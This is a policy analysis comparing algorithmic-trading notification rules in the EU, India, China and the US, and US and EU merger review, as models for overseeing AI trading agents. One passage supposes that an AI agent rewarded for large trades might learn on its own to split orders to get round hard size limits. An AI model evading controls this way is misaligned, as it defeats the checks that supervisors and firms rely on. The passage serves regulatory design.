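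Contact between supervisors matters because some can get details about the firms behind most of their notices only through another country's supervisor. Belgium's supervisor had received two notices as home authority and 58 as venue authority, so at least 56 of the 58 came from firms supervised elsewhere. Finland and Portugal were in much the same position.

Some firms that should have notified may not have. On the largest venues, typically 42% to 60% of members had notified, but on some regional exchanges fewer than 10% had. By 2026 ESMA was describing professional trading without algorithms as an exception. Algorithms had spread since those figures were collected, and some members of small exchanges may have traded by hand, but it is hard to believe that more than nine in ten members of any exchange traded that way.

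Supervisors may also learn little about a broker's clients. A broker that lets clients trade through its own exchange connection must notify supervisors that it does so, but, as ESMA noted, it has no legal duty to report how many clients use the connection. Under RTS 6, the broker must run the clients' orders through its own pre-trade controls. These controls would limit a client's AI agent, but the broker's notice might not reveal that the agent existed.

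ESMA proposed a standard form with 18 fields and a requirement to file "without undue delay". Most respondents to its consultation supported both ideas. Several wanted to know what would count as undue delay. Some opponents thought national supervisors should stay free to ask for whatever they needed.

The form would have made notices much more useful. Firms would use it, for both first notices and updates, to report the number of algorithms of each type, a detailed description of each strategy and any dependence between them. It would still be a poor fit for AI agents. Firms would state whether they provide algorithms or use someone else's, but the form has no field for the supplier's name. It also has no fields for limits, tests or the kill switch, so a supervisor would learn about these only if firms mentioned them in the free text.

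Little came of the proposals. As of January 2025, the directive still did not say when firms had to file. Use of the form, which ESMA had encouraged, appears to have remained voluntary. The EU is now debating a wider reform of its trading rules, but the Council of the EU's *Market Integration and Supervision Package* (2026), a discussion paper for national officials, does not include firms' algorithmic trading notices among its six trading topics. National supervisors had told ESMA that RTS 6 generally worked well, which may explain the lack of urgency.

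### Energy traders also notify an EU agency

Energy traders have had a similar duty since 7 May 2024 under REMIT, the EU's revised regulation on wholesale energy markets. A company that trades electricity or gas by algorithm must notify both the regulator in the country where it is registered and the EU's Agency for the Cooperation of Energy Regulators (ACER).

The notice can be as brief as the one under MiFID II, since the company has to report only its "engagement" in algorithmic trading. But ACER receives all the notices, so it can count the firms without surveying national authorities, as ESMA had to. That would help a supervisor find an AI model shared by firms in ten countries, provided the notices named the model.

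According to ACER's *Revised REMIT brings new obligations for market participants* (2024), the notices are meant to strengthen oversight, improve market transparency and help manage risks. ACER also published an open letter with examples of what counts as algorithmic trading, based on whether the algorithm can work with little or no human intervention.

The law firm Bird & Bird's post *Are you ready for REMIT II?* gives fear of mistaken orders as one of the main reasons for the new rules, and cites a November 2023 incident in Finland to show how much harm one order can do. The firm says all such cases until then appeared to involve human traders. The EU therefore began asking energy companies about their algorithms before any known accident of this kind had involved an algorithm.

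### ESMA's 2026 definitions

In February 2026 ESMA issued a briefing on algorithmic trading, partly in response to a review of pre-trade controls that followed the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. The briefing is not binding (ESMA, 2026), but it is meant to make national supervisors' approaches more consistent.

ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) defines an algorithm as a computerised set of instructions or rules that autonomously determines at least one parameter of an order. ESMA warns that without a shared definition, firms may under-report their algorithms and fail to test or control them properly. The risk is greater when a firm buys its trading system from a supplier, because the system may contain algorithms that supervisors do not directly oversee.

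The definition of algorithmic trading includes cases where a program chooses an order's price and quantity and a trader then approves it. A program that only alerts a trader to an opportunity falls outside the definition, as long as no algorithm executes the resulting order. If a notification rule for AI agents covered only systems that act without human approval, a firm could avoid it by having an employee approve every action as a formality.

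ESMA defines a strategy as a set of decision logic that autonomously pursues a defined trading objective through one or more algorithms. A strategy must produce trading behaviour that supervisors can observe, so that they can trace disorderly or abusive trading to it. ESMA is concerned that some firms may count trading in many instruments and venues as one strategy, while others claim to have thousands. Until firms count in the same way, the number of strategies in a notice will be of little use for comparing firms.

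ESMA counts a change as material if it could affect how an algorithm, system or strategy behaves, how risky it is or whether it complies with the rules. The firm must record the change, approve it and test again, but it does not have to notify anyone. ESMA also warns that a series of small recalibrations can add up to a material change in the model's behaviour that no one has tested.

A firm that uses a bought-in algorithm remains fully responsible for it. ESMA expects the firm's contract to let it monitor, suspend or stop the algorithm without the supplier's consent. If the supplier is outside the EU and has no EU authorisation as an investment firm, the EU firm alone answers to the supervisor. When one firm's algorithm generates orders and another firm executes them, the executing firm is responsible too. These rules give supervisors someone to hold to account, but they do not ensure that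 the firm understands what it has bought. Most firms in the Bank of England's survey did not claim to understand their suppliers' AI deeply.

Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 specifically addresses AI. ESMA therefore advises supervisors to check how firms account for AI in their annual self-assessments, and expects firms to be able to explain how it affects their algorithms' decisions. A supervisor that follows this advice will learn a lot about a firm's AI, but perhaps not until months after the firm starts using it.

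### An agent that writes a new strategy each day

Suppose the Dutch firm now has an AI agent that studies the day's trading each evening, writes a program with new trading rules, tests it on past prices and deploys it the next morning. ESMA's definitions cover the agent even if it never places an order itself, because they include machine-learning strategies that influence orders without executing them.

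The firm could report one strategy a year, because the agent always pursues the same objective, or about 250, because its decision logic is different every trading day. The larger number fits ESMA's purpose better, since a supervisor investigating a bad trade needs to know which day's rules caused it. The count doesn't affect testing, because the firm must test both new strategies before launch and material changes to existing ones. Most of the changes on ESMA's list could easily occur.

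| Kind of material change | ESMA's examples | When it would apply to this agent |
|---|---|---|
| Logic or decision rules | How the algorithm sets price, timing or quantity | Every day |
| Execution behaviour | Order types, splitting of orders, routing | Whenever the new program places orders differently |
| Scope | New instruments, venues or asset classes | Whenever the agent picks a new market |
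| Risk controls | Thresholds, kill-switch logic, alerts | Only if someone changes the limits, or lets the agent do so |
| External dependencies | A new supplier or data feed | When the firm switches to another AI model, and arguably when the supplier updates the current one |
| Adaptive capabilities | Retraining or modifying machine-learning components | When the firm or its supplier retrains the model |

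RTS 6 requires a designated person to authorise every deployment or substantial update. An agent that writes a new program each morning therefore cannot lawfully launch it until that person approves it. After a few months, the person may be approving programs out of habit. A supervisor could check by asking how many they had rejected.

Gradual change is harder to detect. Suppose the agent instead keeps the same program but makes its typical order 1% larger each trading day. No single increase looks material, but after 60 days the orders are 82% larger, and after 250 days they are about twelve times their original size. ESMA expects firms to manage this risk but gives no threshold at which they must test again. A firm could solve much of the problem by comparing each version of the agent with the last one it tested, rather than with the previous day's version.

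A fixed limit on order size would also stop the growth, if the agent could not change or evade it. ESMA expects firms to have "hard blocks" that traders cannot override or evade by splitting a blocked order into smaller ones. It also expects firms to check the combined size of split orders. An agent rewarded for completing large trades might learn to split orders without anyone suggesting it, so both expectations are at least as relevant to agents as to human traders.

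After a year, the firm should have test results, approvals and change records for about 250 programs. Article 17 would not have required the firm to send any new notices. The Dutch supervisor could ask for these records, but the notice it received in 2018 would give it no particular reason to. The German and Spanish supervisors, whose exchanges received the agent's orders, would still know only that the firm traded by algorithm.

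## What changes when each algorithm must be registered?

If an exchange registers each algorithm, it can trace a bad order to one program and stop that program alone, but every change to the program requires a new filing. India has gone furthest, and since April 2026 its brokers have needed an exchange's permission for each algorithm they offer to retail investors. China makes traders report for each account before they start. The United States considered giving officials access to traders' source code, dropped the idea, and now registers some of the people who design algorithms instead.

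### India puts an identifier on every order

India's rules come from *Safer participation of retail investors in Algorithmic trading* (2025), a circular by the country's securities regulator, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI). Small investors had already been automating trades with spreadsheets and software connections to their brokers, but without clear rules, according to the broker Zerodha's *Explaining the latest SEBI algo trading regulations* (2025).

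Suppose a company in Mumbai sells an algorithm that buys a share when its ten-day average price rises above its twenty-day average. The company must first join the exchange's list of approved providers. It then acts as the agent of a broker, which handles customers' complaints and asks the exchange for permission to offer the algorithm. The exchange tests algorithms in simulation and issues an identifier, which every order from the algorithm must carry. If the algorithm malfunctions, the exchange can use its kill switch on orders with that identifier without affecting the broker's other customers.

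The National Stock Exchange (NSE), India's largest, adds safeguards in its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2025). A provider's algorithm must run on the broker's own servers. Algorithms may not send market orders, which trade at whatever price is available, so even a faulty program's orders must specify a price.

What SEBI calls registration is much closer to a licence, because the broker needs the exchange's permission before launching an algorithm and its approval for any later modification.

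The rules are stricter if customers cannot see how an algorithm works. SEBI calls an algorithm "white box" if users can understand its logic and reproduce it, as they could with the moving-average rule. If they cannot, it is a "black box", and the seller must register as a research analyst and keep a detailed research report on it. Whenever the logic changes, the seller must register it as a new algorithm and write a new report. The seller only has to confirm to the exchange that the report exists, so, as in Europe, it shares the details only if asked.

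### Ten orders a second

Investors who write their own algorithms need to register them only if they exceed NSE's limit of ten orders per second. Orders within that limit still count as algorithmic but carry a generic identifier, according to the broker Angel One. Under NSE's *Corrigendum to “Safer participation of Retail investors in Algorithmic trading”* (2025), the code on such an order begins with twelve fours, followed by a digit that marks it as algorithmic. The exchange can tell that a customer's own software sent the order but cannot identify the specific program.

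Few self-written programs are likely to need registration. Zerodha already limited its customers to ten orders per second and expected little to change for them. NSE's share market is open for six and a quarter hours a day, so a program running at exactly ten orders per second could send 225,000 orders a day without its own identifier.

A limit on order speed makes sense for an exchange worried about overloading its systems, but it is a poor guide to the harm an AI agent could do to its owner. An agent that takes a minute to process each trade will never come near ten orders per second, yet it could put its owner's retirement savings into a single share with one order.

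The exemption also gives sellers and brokers a reason to pass off ordinary customers as programmers. NSE warned them against this in November 2026, according to Business Standard's *Street signs* (2026). Customers who use the exemption must sign an undertaking that they are eligible, and must give up access to the exchange's complaints process for losses caused by the algorithm's logic. A broker that fails to get the undertaking may face a penalty of 5,000 rupees per client, capped at 100,000 rupees (roughly $1,000), which is reached at 20 clients.

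AI will make the exemption for investors who develop algorithms "using programming knowledge" harder to police. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a trading program, and cannot read the result, has arguably developed an algorithm without that knowledge. In a comment on Zerodha's explanation, one reader asked whether a trader could change strategy 20 times a day for two years as a way of learning, which would mean about 10,000 strategies. If the trader wrote them and stayed below the speed limit, none would need registration.

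### Eight months of delays

SEBI originally wanted the rules to apply from 1 August 2025. NSE published its detailed requirements only ten days before that date, and the exchanges were still changing theirs in late September. After two postponements, SEBI (2025) let brokers that were ready start on 1 October and gave the rest until 1 April 2026.

In the meantime, the later brokers had to apply to register at least one strategy by the end of October, complete some registrations by the end of November, and take part in a test session by 3 January. SEBI barred any that missed these dates from signing up new retail customers for this kind of trading. Most brokers had said they needed more time to change their systems, which suggests that the identifiers and connections caused more trouble than the forms.

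There is little evidence yet on whether registering algorithms has been worth the effort. NSE publishes a list of approved providers, but neither SEBI nor the exchanges appear to have published how many algorithms brokers have registered, how long approval takes, or how often an identifier has helped stop a faulty program. SEBI will issue its guidelines on AI separately. Its chairman said in October 2026 that they would include kill switches and human oversight, according to IANS's *SEBI plans graded broker compliance, AI sandbox and corporate bond market reforms* (2026). Business Today's *SEBI's AI rules* (2026) reported that SEBI was still preparing them in late November.

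### China requires a report before the first trade

The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC) proposed something similar ten years earlier, after Chinese share prices crashed in the summer of 2015. Many people blamed the crash on program trading, the Chinese term for trading in which a computer generates or places the orders. Investors understood little about it, according to 民生财富研究中心's *我国程序化交易监管政策分析* (2016), a paper published by a Tsinghua University institute. Under rules the CSRC drafted that October, traders would have had to declare information and pass a check before starting (中国证监会, *《证券期货市场程序化交易管理办法（征求意见稿）》起草说明*, 2015).

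National rules took much longer. A duty to report to the exchange was added to the Securities Law in 2019, the stock exchanges issued reporting rules in September 2023, and the CSRC's own rules took effect in October 2024. By then program trading made up over 25% of trading in the main class of mainland shares, as Ge noted in *CSRC Issued Rules to Fill in Gaps in Program Trading Regulation* (2024).

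The Shanghai Stock Exchange (上海证券交易所) has applied its own detailed rules since 7 July 2025. A broker's client reports to the broker, which must check and confirm the information before the client may start algorithmic trading. The broker then has five trading days to report to the exchange. Brokers trading for themselves and institutions with their own connection report directly to the exchange and wait for its confirmation.

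In a typical report, a fund might state that it has 200 million yuan from investors and another 50 million borrowed from a named source. It might add that it trades expecting sharp price falls to reverse, sends at most 40 orders per second and 6,000 per day, and uses version 3.2 of a named developer's program. A European firm has to include far less in its notice. The developer's name would also help the exchange find software that many traders share, but it may not identify the supplier of the AI model inside, which the developer may have rented from another company.

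Under these rules, as in a non-objection regime, a trader cannot proceed until the officials reply. But the officials confirm only that they have received the information. The exchange states that accepting a report does not mean it has judged the trader's strategy or systems to be safe or lawful.

Accounts that trade at high frequency must supply more: the location of their servers, a test report and a plan for system failures. An account falls into this group if it sends at least 300 orders and cancellations in one second, or at least 20,000 in one day. An average of 1.4 messages per second through the four-hour trading day is enough to reach the daily threshold. A trader at the limit of India's exemption would exceed it more than eleven times over. (Funds that merely split large orders to avoid moving the price can escape the extra filing.)

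The biggest difference between China and Europe is that Chinese exchanges regularly compare each account's trading with the strategy and order rates in its report. If they do not match, the exchange can warn the trader, summon the trader for a talk, or suspend the account. For example, a trader who reports 40 orders per second but sends 200 gives the exchange a simple reason to investigate. By contrast, ESMA found that few European supervisors asked for details of firms' strategies.

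The system picks up changes more slowly. Traders must file an update when they adopt a new main strategy or software version, or stop program trading, but most have until the fifth trading day of the following month. A fund that changed its software on 2 March could run the new version for five weeks before it had to tell the exchange.

The rules aim partly to address risks that no single trader creates. The Shanghai exchange had pointed to "strategy convergence and trading resonance", according to Global Times' *China's stock exchanges ramp up scrutiny of program trading* (2025), meaning that many programs may sell at once because they follow similar strategies. Reports that describe strategies in comparable terms could reveal some of this overlap in advance.

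The authorities have published only a few figures. In 2023 the CSRC estimated that a very small share of existing accounts would have to report, and that most of these belonged to institutions, according to 中国证券报 (2023), a securities newspaper. In July 2024 it said that about 1,600 accounts traded at high frequency, over 20% fewer than at the start of the year. Trading that met the exchanges' criteria for abnormal behaviour had fallen by nearly 60% in three months. The exchanges had tightened their monitoring over the same period, so the reports may have contributed little to these declines.

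China has since extended the approach. Investors who buy Shanghai shares through Hong Kong must report through their Hong Kong broker. In June 2025 the CSRC issued rules for futures markets that also require a report before trading, according to Zhitong Finance's *The Securities Regulatory Commission issued the “Regulations on the Administration of Programmatic* (2025).

### The American fight over source code

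In November 2015 the US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT). It would have required some firms that traded for themselves through a direct connection to an exchange to register with the CFTC. Automated traders would have had to test their systems, use pre-trade controls and send annual reports to exchanges. The proposal would have registered firms rather than individual algorithms, but each firm would also have had to keep its source code available for CFTC or Justice Department officials to inspect on request.

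The main objection was that CFTC officials could have obtained the code without a subpoena, a formal legal demand that a firm can challenge in court. Trading firms said their code was their most valuable secret, and that a leak from a government computer could let rivals copy a strategy or trade against it. The CFTC also had a reasonable argument, because it could already inspect firms' other business records without a subpoena and might need the code to work out why a market had crashed.

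In November 2016 the CFTC offered a compromise. Its commissioners would have to approve each request for code, either through a subpoena or through a "special call", a demand issued by the commission itself. The new version also covered only firms that traded at least 20,000 contracts a day on average, which cut the estimated number of firms from about 420 to 120. J. Christopher Giancarlo, a commissioner who had opposed the access rule, argued that a special call still lacked a subpoena's protections. He became head of the agency two months later, and Regulation AT went no further.

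The CFTC withdrew it in 2020 and adopted three principles instead. Exchanges must have rules to prevent and limit disruptions from electronic trading, must apply pre-trade controls to all electronic orders, and must promptly tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. Traders do not have to notify the CFTC of their algorithms.

In American share trading, the registration rule applies to people instead of algorithms. Since January 2017, FINRA has required brokers' employees to pass an exam and register as securities traders if they are primarily responsible for designing or significantly modifying a trading algorithm, or if they supervise that work from day to day. A junior programmer who codes someone else's design does not have to register. If a broker buys an algorithm off the shelf and leaves it largely unmodified, the employee who monitors its performance must register instead.

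Registering a person gives FINRA someone qualified to question and, if necessary, ban. Each person needs to pass only one exam, however often the algorithm changes. But FINRA learns nothing about what the algorithm does from the registration.

### Tracing an order

Imagine that 4,000 small investors sell the same share within a minute and its price collapses. In India, the exchange might see that 3,500 of the orders carry the same algorithm's identifier and immediately block further orders from that algorithm. If the investors had used self-written programs below the speed limit, the exchange would see only the generic identifier and have to go through their brokers. In Shanghai, officials could look up the accounts' reports and might find that most named the same software. American investigators could identify the brokers and customers but would have to ask what software they had used.

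| System | What goes on the register | What a change of strategy requires | What an order leads back to |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, algorithms that brokers offer | Each algorithm | Approval, or a fresh registration if the logic is undisclosed | One algorithm |
| India, self-written and below the speed limit | No algorithm | Nothing | An investor |
| China | Each account's strategy and software | An update early the next month | An account and its latest report |
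| US futures | No algorithm | No filing with the CFTC | A firm or operator |
| US shares, FINRA's rule | The algorithm's main designers | Nothing, unless a new person takes charge | A broker and customer |

Supervisors can require an identifier for each algorithm without having to approve the algorithm. EU firms already put a code for the responsible algorithm in their transaction reports, but they choose the codes themselves, so a supervisor has to ask the firm what a code refers to. India's identifiers are more useful because the exchange issues them and already has a file on each algorithm. A supervisor could get much of the same benefit by issuing a number when a firm files its notice and letting the firm start at once.

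Most of the extra burden in India comes from getting changes approved. The Dutch firm's agent writes a new trading program every evening. If Indian brokers offered such an agent to customers without disclosing its logic, its seller would need about 250 new registrations a year. If each took even two days, no program could start on the morning it was written for. China's monthly updates would mean at most 12 filings a year. FINRA would require no new filing as long as the same person remained in charge.

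### Can a language-model agent count as one algorithm?

A language-model agent is hard to register in a system designed for fixed logic. Suppose the Mumbai company replaces its moving-average rule with an agent that reads the morning's news and chooses which shares to buy. Even if the company published the agent's instructions, customers could not reliably reproduce its decisions, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Under SEBI's definitions, the agent would almost certainly be a black box.

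It is much harder to tell when an agent's logic has changed. The firm should clearly register the agent again if the supplier replaces the underlying model, and probably also if someone rewrites its instructions to favour smaller companies. But suppose the agent notes on Monday that airline shares fell after oil prices rose, and rereads the note on Tuesday before deciding what to buy. It may now trade differently, even though nobody has edited anything. The agent could hardly operate if every such note required a new registration, but if none did, the file might after six months describe an agent that behaves quite differently from the one in the market.

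The company could freeze the model version, the instructions and the agent's memory. The agent would then be fairly close to a fixed algorithm, although it could still react unpredictably to news unlike anything in its tests. Freezing would also stop the agent from learning, which may be why customers wanted it, and the supplier might withdraw the frozen model version anyway. An agent that writes ordinary programs is easier to register, because each program is fixed once finished and can have its own identifier.

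China avoids part of the problem by comparing reports with actual trading, since the comparison depends on what an account does rather than on how its software reasons. If an agent goes from sending 50 orders a day to sending 5,000, the exchange can notice without knowing why. The comparison works less well for strategy. If a firm reports that its agent "buys and sells shares in response to news", the description is so broad that almost no trade could contradict it.

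Access to source code would help less than it would have in 2015. The Mumbai company's code might be a few hundred lines that send the news to a supplier's model and turn its answer into an order. The reasons for a bad trade would lie mostly in the model, which the company may not have. To investigate the trade, officials would need to know which model version the agent used, what instructions and notes it had, and what it read that morning. The identifier on the order would lead them to the right company, but they could reconstruct the decision only if the company had kept those records.

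## How does merger notification give an authority time to act?

Merger notification gives an authority time because companies must wait after they file, and officials can extend the wait for the few deals that worry them. American merger law is stricter than the European rule that lets a trading firm keep trading once it files its notice, but looser than the Indian rule that bars a broker from launching an algorithm until the exchange approves it. American officials receive notice of about 2,000 deals a year, ask detailed questions about a few dozen and go to court over a handful. Economists have studied what happened after Congress stopped requiring notice of smaller deals, which is the closest thing to an experiment on whether a duty to notify is useful.

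### From filing to court

In July 2024 Edwards Lifesciences, an American maker of heart valves, agreed to buy JenaValve Technology for $945 million. Each company was developing a device to treat a leaking aortic valve without open-heart surgery.

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 (HSR) requires companies to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Justice Department before completing a deal above a certain size. The threshold rises with the economy, from $119.5 million when Edwards signed to about $134 million now. Buyer and seller each file a form, and the buyer pays a fee. In 2025 fees ranged from $30,000 for the smallest reportable deals to $2.39 million for those worth more than about $5.6 billion.

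The companies then normally have to wait 30 days. If neither agency acts in that time, the companies may complete the deal without receiving an answer. They can also ask the agencies to end the wait early. A buyer that expects objections can withdraw its filing and submit it again, which gives officials another 30 days to resolve their concerns.

An agency that is still worried issues a "second request", a demand for internal documents and data. The companies cannot close the deal until both have substantially complied and another 30 days have passed, so how long they wait depends partly on how quickly they produce the documents. They often agree to wait longer. On 2 December 2026, the FTC sued to block the $5.5 billion merger of Cintas and UniFirst, two suppliers of work uniforms, about two months after the companies certified that they had complied.

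When the time runs out, the agency cannot forbid the merger on its own and has to persuade a judge to block it. In August 2025, more than a year after Edwards signed a deal to buy JenaValve, the FTC sued to stop it, arguing that the two companies were the only ones with clinical trials of the device under way. The judge temporarily blocked the deal, and the companies abandoned it. According to the FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*, Edwards had completed its purchase of the next closest rival 24 hours before it signed the JenaValve deal.

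The agencies sometimes lose. In another 2025 case, a court refused to stop the investment firm GTCR from buying Surmodics, which makes coatings for medical devices. GTCR had by then agreed to sell part of its own coatings business, so the FTC still got some of what it wanted.

### The Commission has to clear the deal

In the European Union, companies above certain size thresholds may not merge until the European Commission clears the deal. The thresholds depend on the companies' sales rather than the price of the deal. The main test is met if the companies together sell more than €5 billion worldwide and at least two of them each sell more than €250 million in the EU. The Commission normally has 25 working days to clear the merger, with or without conditions, or to open an in-depth investigation, which takes another 90 working days or more. The Commission can then prohibit the merger by its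 own decision, and companies that disagree have to challenge it in court.

The American process is closer to a notification, because the companies may proceed if officials stay silent, and officials need a judge to stop them. The European process is closer to a licence, but the companies do not have to prove that their merger is harmless. The Commission has to show that it would significantly impede competition, and the law treats the merger as cleared if the Commission misses its deadline. This deadline rule rarely matters, partly because companies discuss drafts with officials, sometimes for months, before they file and the clock starts. Buyers of British financial firms also complain about delays before the clock starts.

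A financial supervisor would have an advantage over the FTC, because it does not have to win a lawsuit before imposing conditions on a bank it licenses.

### A cheap first filing and an expensive second one

Few American deals go beyond the first stage of review. The table gives the figures for the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the latest year with final numbers.

| Stage | Deals | Share of deals open to a second request |
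|---|---|---|
| Reported to the agencies | 2,006 | |
| Open to a second request | 1,944 | 100% |
| Investigated by one of the agencies | 189 | 9.7% |
| Second request issued | 41 | 2.1% |
| Enforcement action against a reported deal | 16 | about 0.8% |

The last row is approximate because some of those deals, including JenaValve, began in an earlier year. The agencies also acted against two deals that companies had not reported under the Act. Of the 18 total actions, five began as lawsuits and five as formal settlements. Companies abandoned four deals and restructured four others after officials raised concerns.

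The number of reported deals has risen since. Robinson (2026), in *November HSR reported transactions jump to 260 as fiscal 2027 moves ahead*, counted 2,555 deals in the FTC's preliminary figures for the following year. Preliminary counts tend to be revised down. If this one falls by 4.5%, as the previous year's did, the total will be about 2,440.

The two stages limit the work required for harmless deals. The FTC estimates that the traditional form takes an average of 37 hours to complete. Companies already have much of the required material, such as studies in which their executives discussed competitors and market shares. To answer a second request, companies can have to search hundreds of thousands of documents, and lawyers and economists may work on it for months. About 98% of companies never have to do this. Rules for AI agents could work the same way, with a short notice for every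 deployment and detailed questions for only a few.

Officials can also end the waiting period early for harmless deals, but their willingness to do so has varied. In fiscal 2020 they granted 861 of 1,133 requests for early termination. They suspended the practice in February 2021, and in fiscal 2024 they granted three of 858 requests. In 2025 they granted 265 of 911. In the years between, hundreds of companies with harmless deals waited the full 30 days, because the statutory waiting period runs its full length unless officials end it early.

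Second requests may become a smaller step up from an initial review. In July 2026 the Justice Department introduced a "targeted" version and a model timing agreement (Law360, *Assessing DOJ Antitrust's New, Faster Merger Review Option*). The law firm Akin Gump's *Agency Time Report* (2026) found that the agencies had made formal statements about only a fraction of the known second-request investigations that closed in 2025, so companies planning a similar deal have to guess what officials concluded.

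The agencies tend to look more closely at larger deals. In fiscal 2025 they issued second requests for four of the 19 deals worth more than $10 billion and for none of the 61 worth between $100 million and $150 million. But the results after Congress raised the notification threshold in 2001 cast doubt on whether small deals are harmless and whether Congress could safely raise the threshold again.

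### What happened when small deals became exempt

Until 2001, companies generally had to report deals worth more than $10–15 million. Congress then raised the threshold to $50 million but did not change which mergers were legal. The agencies could still challenge a merger of any size, but they had to find out about unreported mergers some other way.

In *Stealth Consolidation* (2019), the economist Thomas Wollmann used this change to test the effect of notification. He compared newly exempt deals with larger ones that companies still had to report. Within each group, he compared mergers between companies in the same industry with other mergers. Officials are much more likely to object when competitors merge, so competitors had the most to gain from the exemption. If a strong economy had been driving mergers, their numbers should have risen together in all the groups.

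After some mergers became exempt from notification, notifications fell by 70% and investigations by 90%, as Wollmann recalls in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*. Among the newly exempt deals, mergers within an industry rose sharply. *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (Wollmann 2018) puts the increase at about 324 mergers a year. The companies bought in these extra mergers had combined sales of roughly $50 billion over ten years. (The appendix gives $53 billion, but the figures it multiplies come to $50 billion.) The estimates hardly changed when deals above $150 million, which might be a poor comparison for small ones, were left out.

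The American agencies kept all their legal powers over small mergers but almost stopped investigating them. This is the most relevant result for AI agents because it suggests that officials seldom use such powers when nothing prompts them to. It weakens the common argument that a new duty to notify is unnecessary because financial supervisors can already ask a bank about any AI agent it runs.

The study provides less evidence on whether the extra mergers did any harm. Stapp (2019) pointed out in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* that the industry categories are far broader than the markets in which companies compete, so two funeral homes a thousand miles apart count as the same industry. Too few mergers were also blocked to show whether enforcement had weakened, with 13 a year before the change and nine after. And companies might have been avoiding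 the expense of a review, or the risk of a mistaken one, rather than hiding harmful deals.

This last objection is only partly convincing. Every newly exempt deal avoided the paperwork, but the surge was in mergers within an industry. Still, a review costs competitors more than other companies, even when their merger is harmless, so some of the extra deals may well have been good ones. Wollmann agreed that the results did not show which threshold would be best.

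### Dialysis clinics and hospitals

In *How to Get Away with Merger*, Wollmann looked for harm in an industry where it would be easier to measure. Patients with failing kidneys need dialysis several times a week, so they use a clinic near home. Medicare, the public health insurance programme, largely sets the prices, and clinics compete on quality. A clinic is worth only $3–5 million, so a company could buy its only local competitor, or a chain of a dozen clinics, without having to notify the authorities.

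Clinics changed hands about 4,000 times between 1996 and 2017, and companies had to report roughly half of these purchases. When a reportable purchase would have left a town with very little competition, the FTC made the buyer sell the clinic in nearly 90% of cases. It almost never did so for comparable exempt purchases, even when they created a monopoly. After exempt purchases that greatly reduced local competition, patients' survival rate fell two percentage points from 86%, and the share who were hospitalized rose four points from 64%.

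Wollmann then used a model of the industry to estimate the effect of requiring companies to report every purchase. The estimated benefits, mainly longer lives, were worth $2.1 billion, and the extra cost to the government was $10 million. The cost is low partly because of deterrence. A company that expects the FTC to block a purchase will usually not propose it, so officials have nothing to investigate.

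The estimate leaves out the companies' costs. If all 2,000 or so exempt purchases had needed two separate filings of 37 hours each, at $600 an hour, the companies would have paid about $90 million. Total costs would then have been ten times higher, and the benefits would still have exceeded them by about 20 to 1. Second requests would increase the companies' costs, while grouping several clinics into one filing would reduce them. The benefits are less certain, since they depend on the model and on the dollar value assigned to a year of life.

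The findings for hospitals are different. Brand, Garmon and Rosenbaum (2023), in *In the Shadow of Antitrust Enforcement*, studied 558 hospital mergers between 2009 and 2016 and found that prices rose by about 5% on average. They found no evidence that prices rose more after mergers that the hospitals did not have to report. They had the FTC's own records of which hospitals had filed, whereas studies of other industries have often had to infer this from the size of the deal.

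Insurers may explain the difference. They negotiate prices with hospitals, notice planned mergers, and have good reason to complain to the authorities. A dialysis patient probably does not know who owns the next clinic. If this is right, a duty to notify is most useful where nobody else would alert the authorities. The bank's cash agent seems closer to the dialysis case, since few customers would notice losing a little interest. If an agent sends bad orders to an exchange, the other traders' lawyers will soon contact its owner.

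### Staying below the threshold

Companies do not seem to have avoided notification by slightly lowering the prices of their deals. The Act forbids structuring a deal to avoid filing, and Wollmann found no cluster of deals just under $50 million. In his data, 293 companies sold for exactly $50 million, and about as many sold for slightly less than that as for slightly more.

Companies kept quiet about exempt deals. Law firms warned clients that announcing such a deal could draw the authorities' attention to it. After 2001, deals with an undisclosed price increased by nearly 50% relative to those with a published price. Buyers can also acquire small competitors one at a time, so that no single purchase is large enough to report.

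Some authorities have responded by widening the duty to notify. Australia made notification mandatory for large mergers in 2026, and several American states now require notice of smaller healthcare deals. Other authorities have acquired call-in powers, which let them review deals that companies didn't have to notify. These powers keep the burden on ordinary companies low, but officials still have to hear about the deal. They also leave companies unsure whether a deal will be reviewed, which was the issue in Europe's best-known case on the subject.

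In 2020 the American gene-sequencing company Illumina agreed to buy Grail, which was developing a blood test for cancer. Grail had no sales in Europe, so the companies did not have to notify anyone there. The European Commission wanted to review the deal anyway. It had begun encouraging national authorities to refer mergers to it even when they had no power to review those mergers themselves, and France referred this one in 2021. Illumina completed the purchase that August without waiting for the Commission's decision. The Commission fined it €432 million for closing early and ordered it to sell Grail.

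In September 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had no jurisdiction over Illumina's acquisition of Grail, because a national authority cannot refer a merger that it has no power to examine under its own law. The court stressed that companies must be able to tell in advance whether they have to notify a merger. The Commission withdrew its decisions, including the fine, but Illumina had already divested Grail that June after also fighting the FTC.

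Under the ruling, a country can still give its own authority a call-in power and then refer the cases it calls in. Italy used such a power in 2024 to refer the chipmaker Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software manages AI computing. The Commission cleared the deal that December, but Nvidia challenged the referral in court. The case suggests that any call-in power over AI agents should be written into law, with stated grounds for using it, before a supervisor needs it.

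### Penalties for closing early

A waiting period needs a penalty large enough to make companies wait. In the United States, the maximum penalty in 2025 was $53,088 for each day of a violation. A year's delay in filing could have cost Edwards up to $19.4 million, about 2% of what it had offered for JenaValve. The EU can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide sales, which is a much better deterrent for a large firm.

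The buyer must also stay out of the target's operations during the waiting period. In a case over a $1.4 billion oil deal, three companies agreed to pay $5.6 million because the seller had let the buyer's side take over significant parts of its daily operations before closing. The agencies generally do not seek penalties the first time a company mistakenly fails to file, however, if it promptly reports and explains the mistake. They received 31 late "corrective" filings in fiscal 2025.

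A false filing is more serious than a late one because officials decide within 30 days, largely from what the companies send them. The Justice Department sued the investment firm KKR in January 2025, alleging that it had altered documents in some filings, withheld other documents, and sometimes not filed at all. A proposed $250 million penalty was before the court in December 2026.

### How much may a first filing ask?

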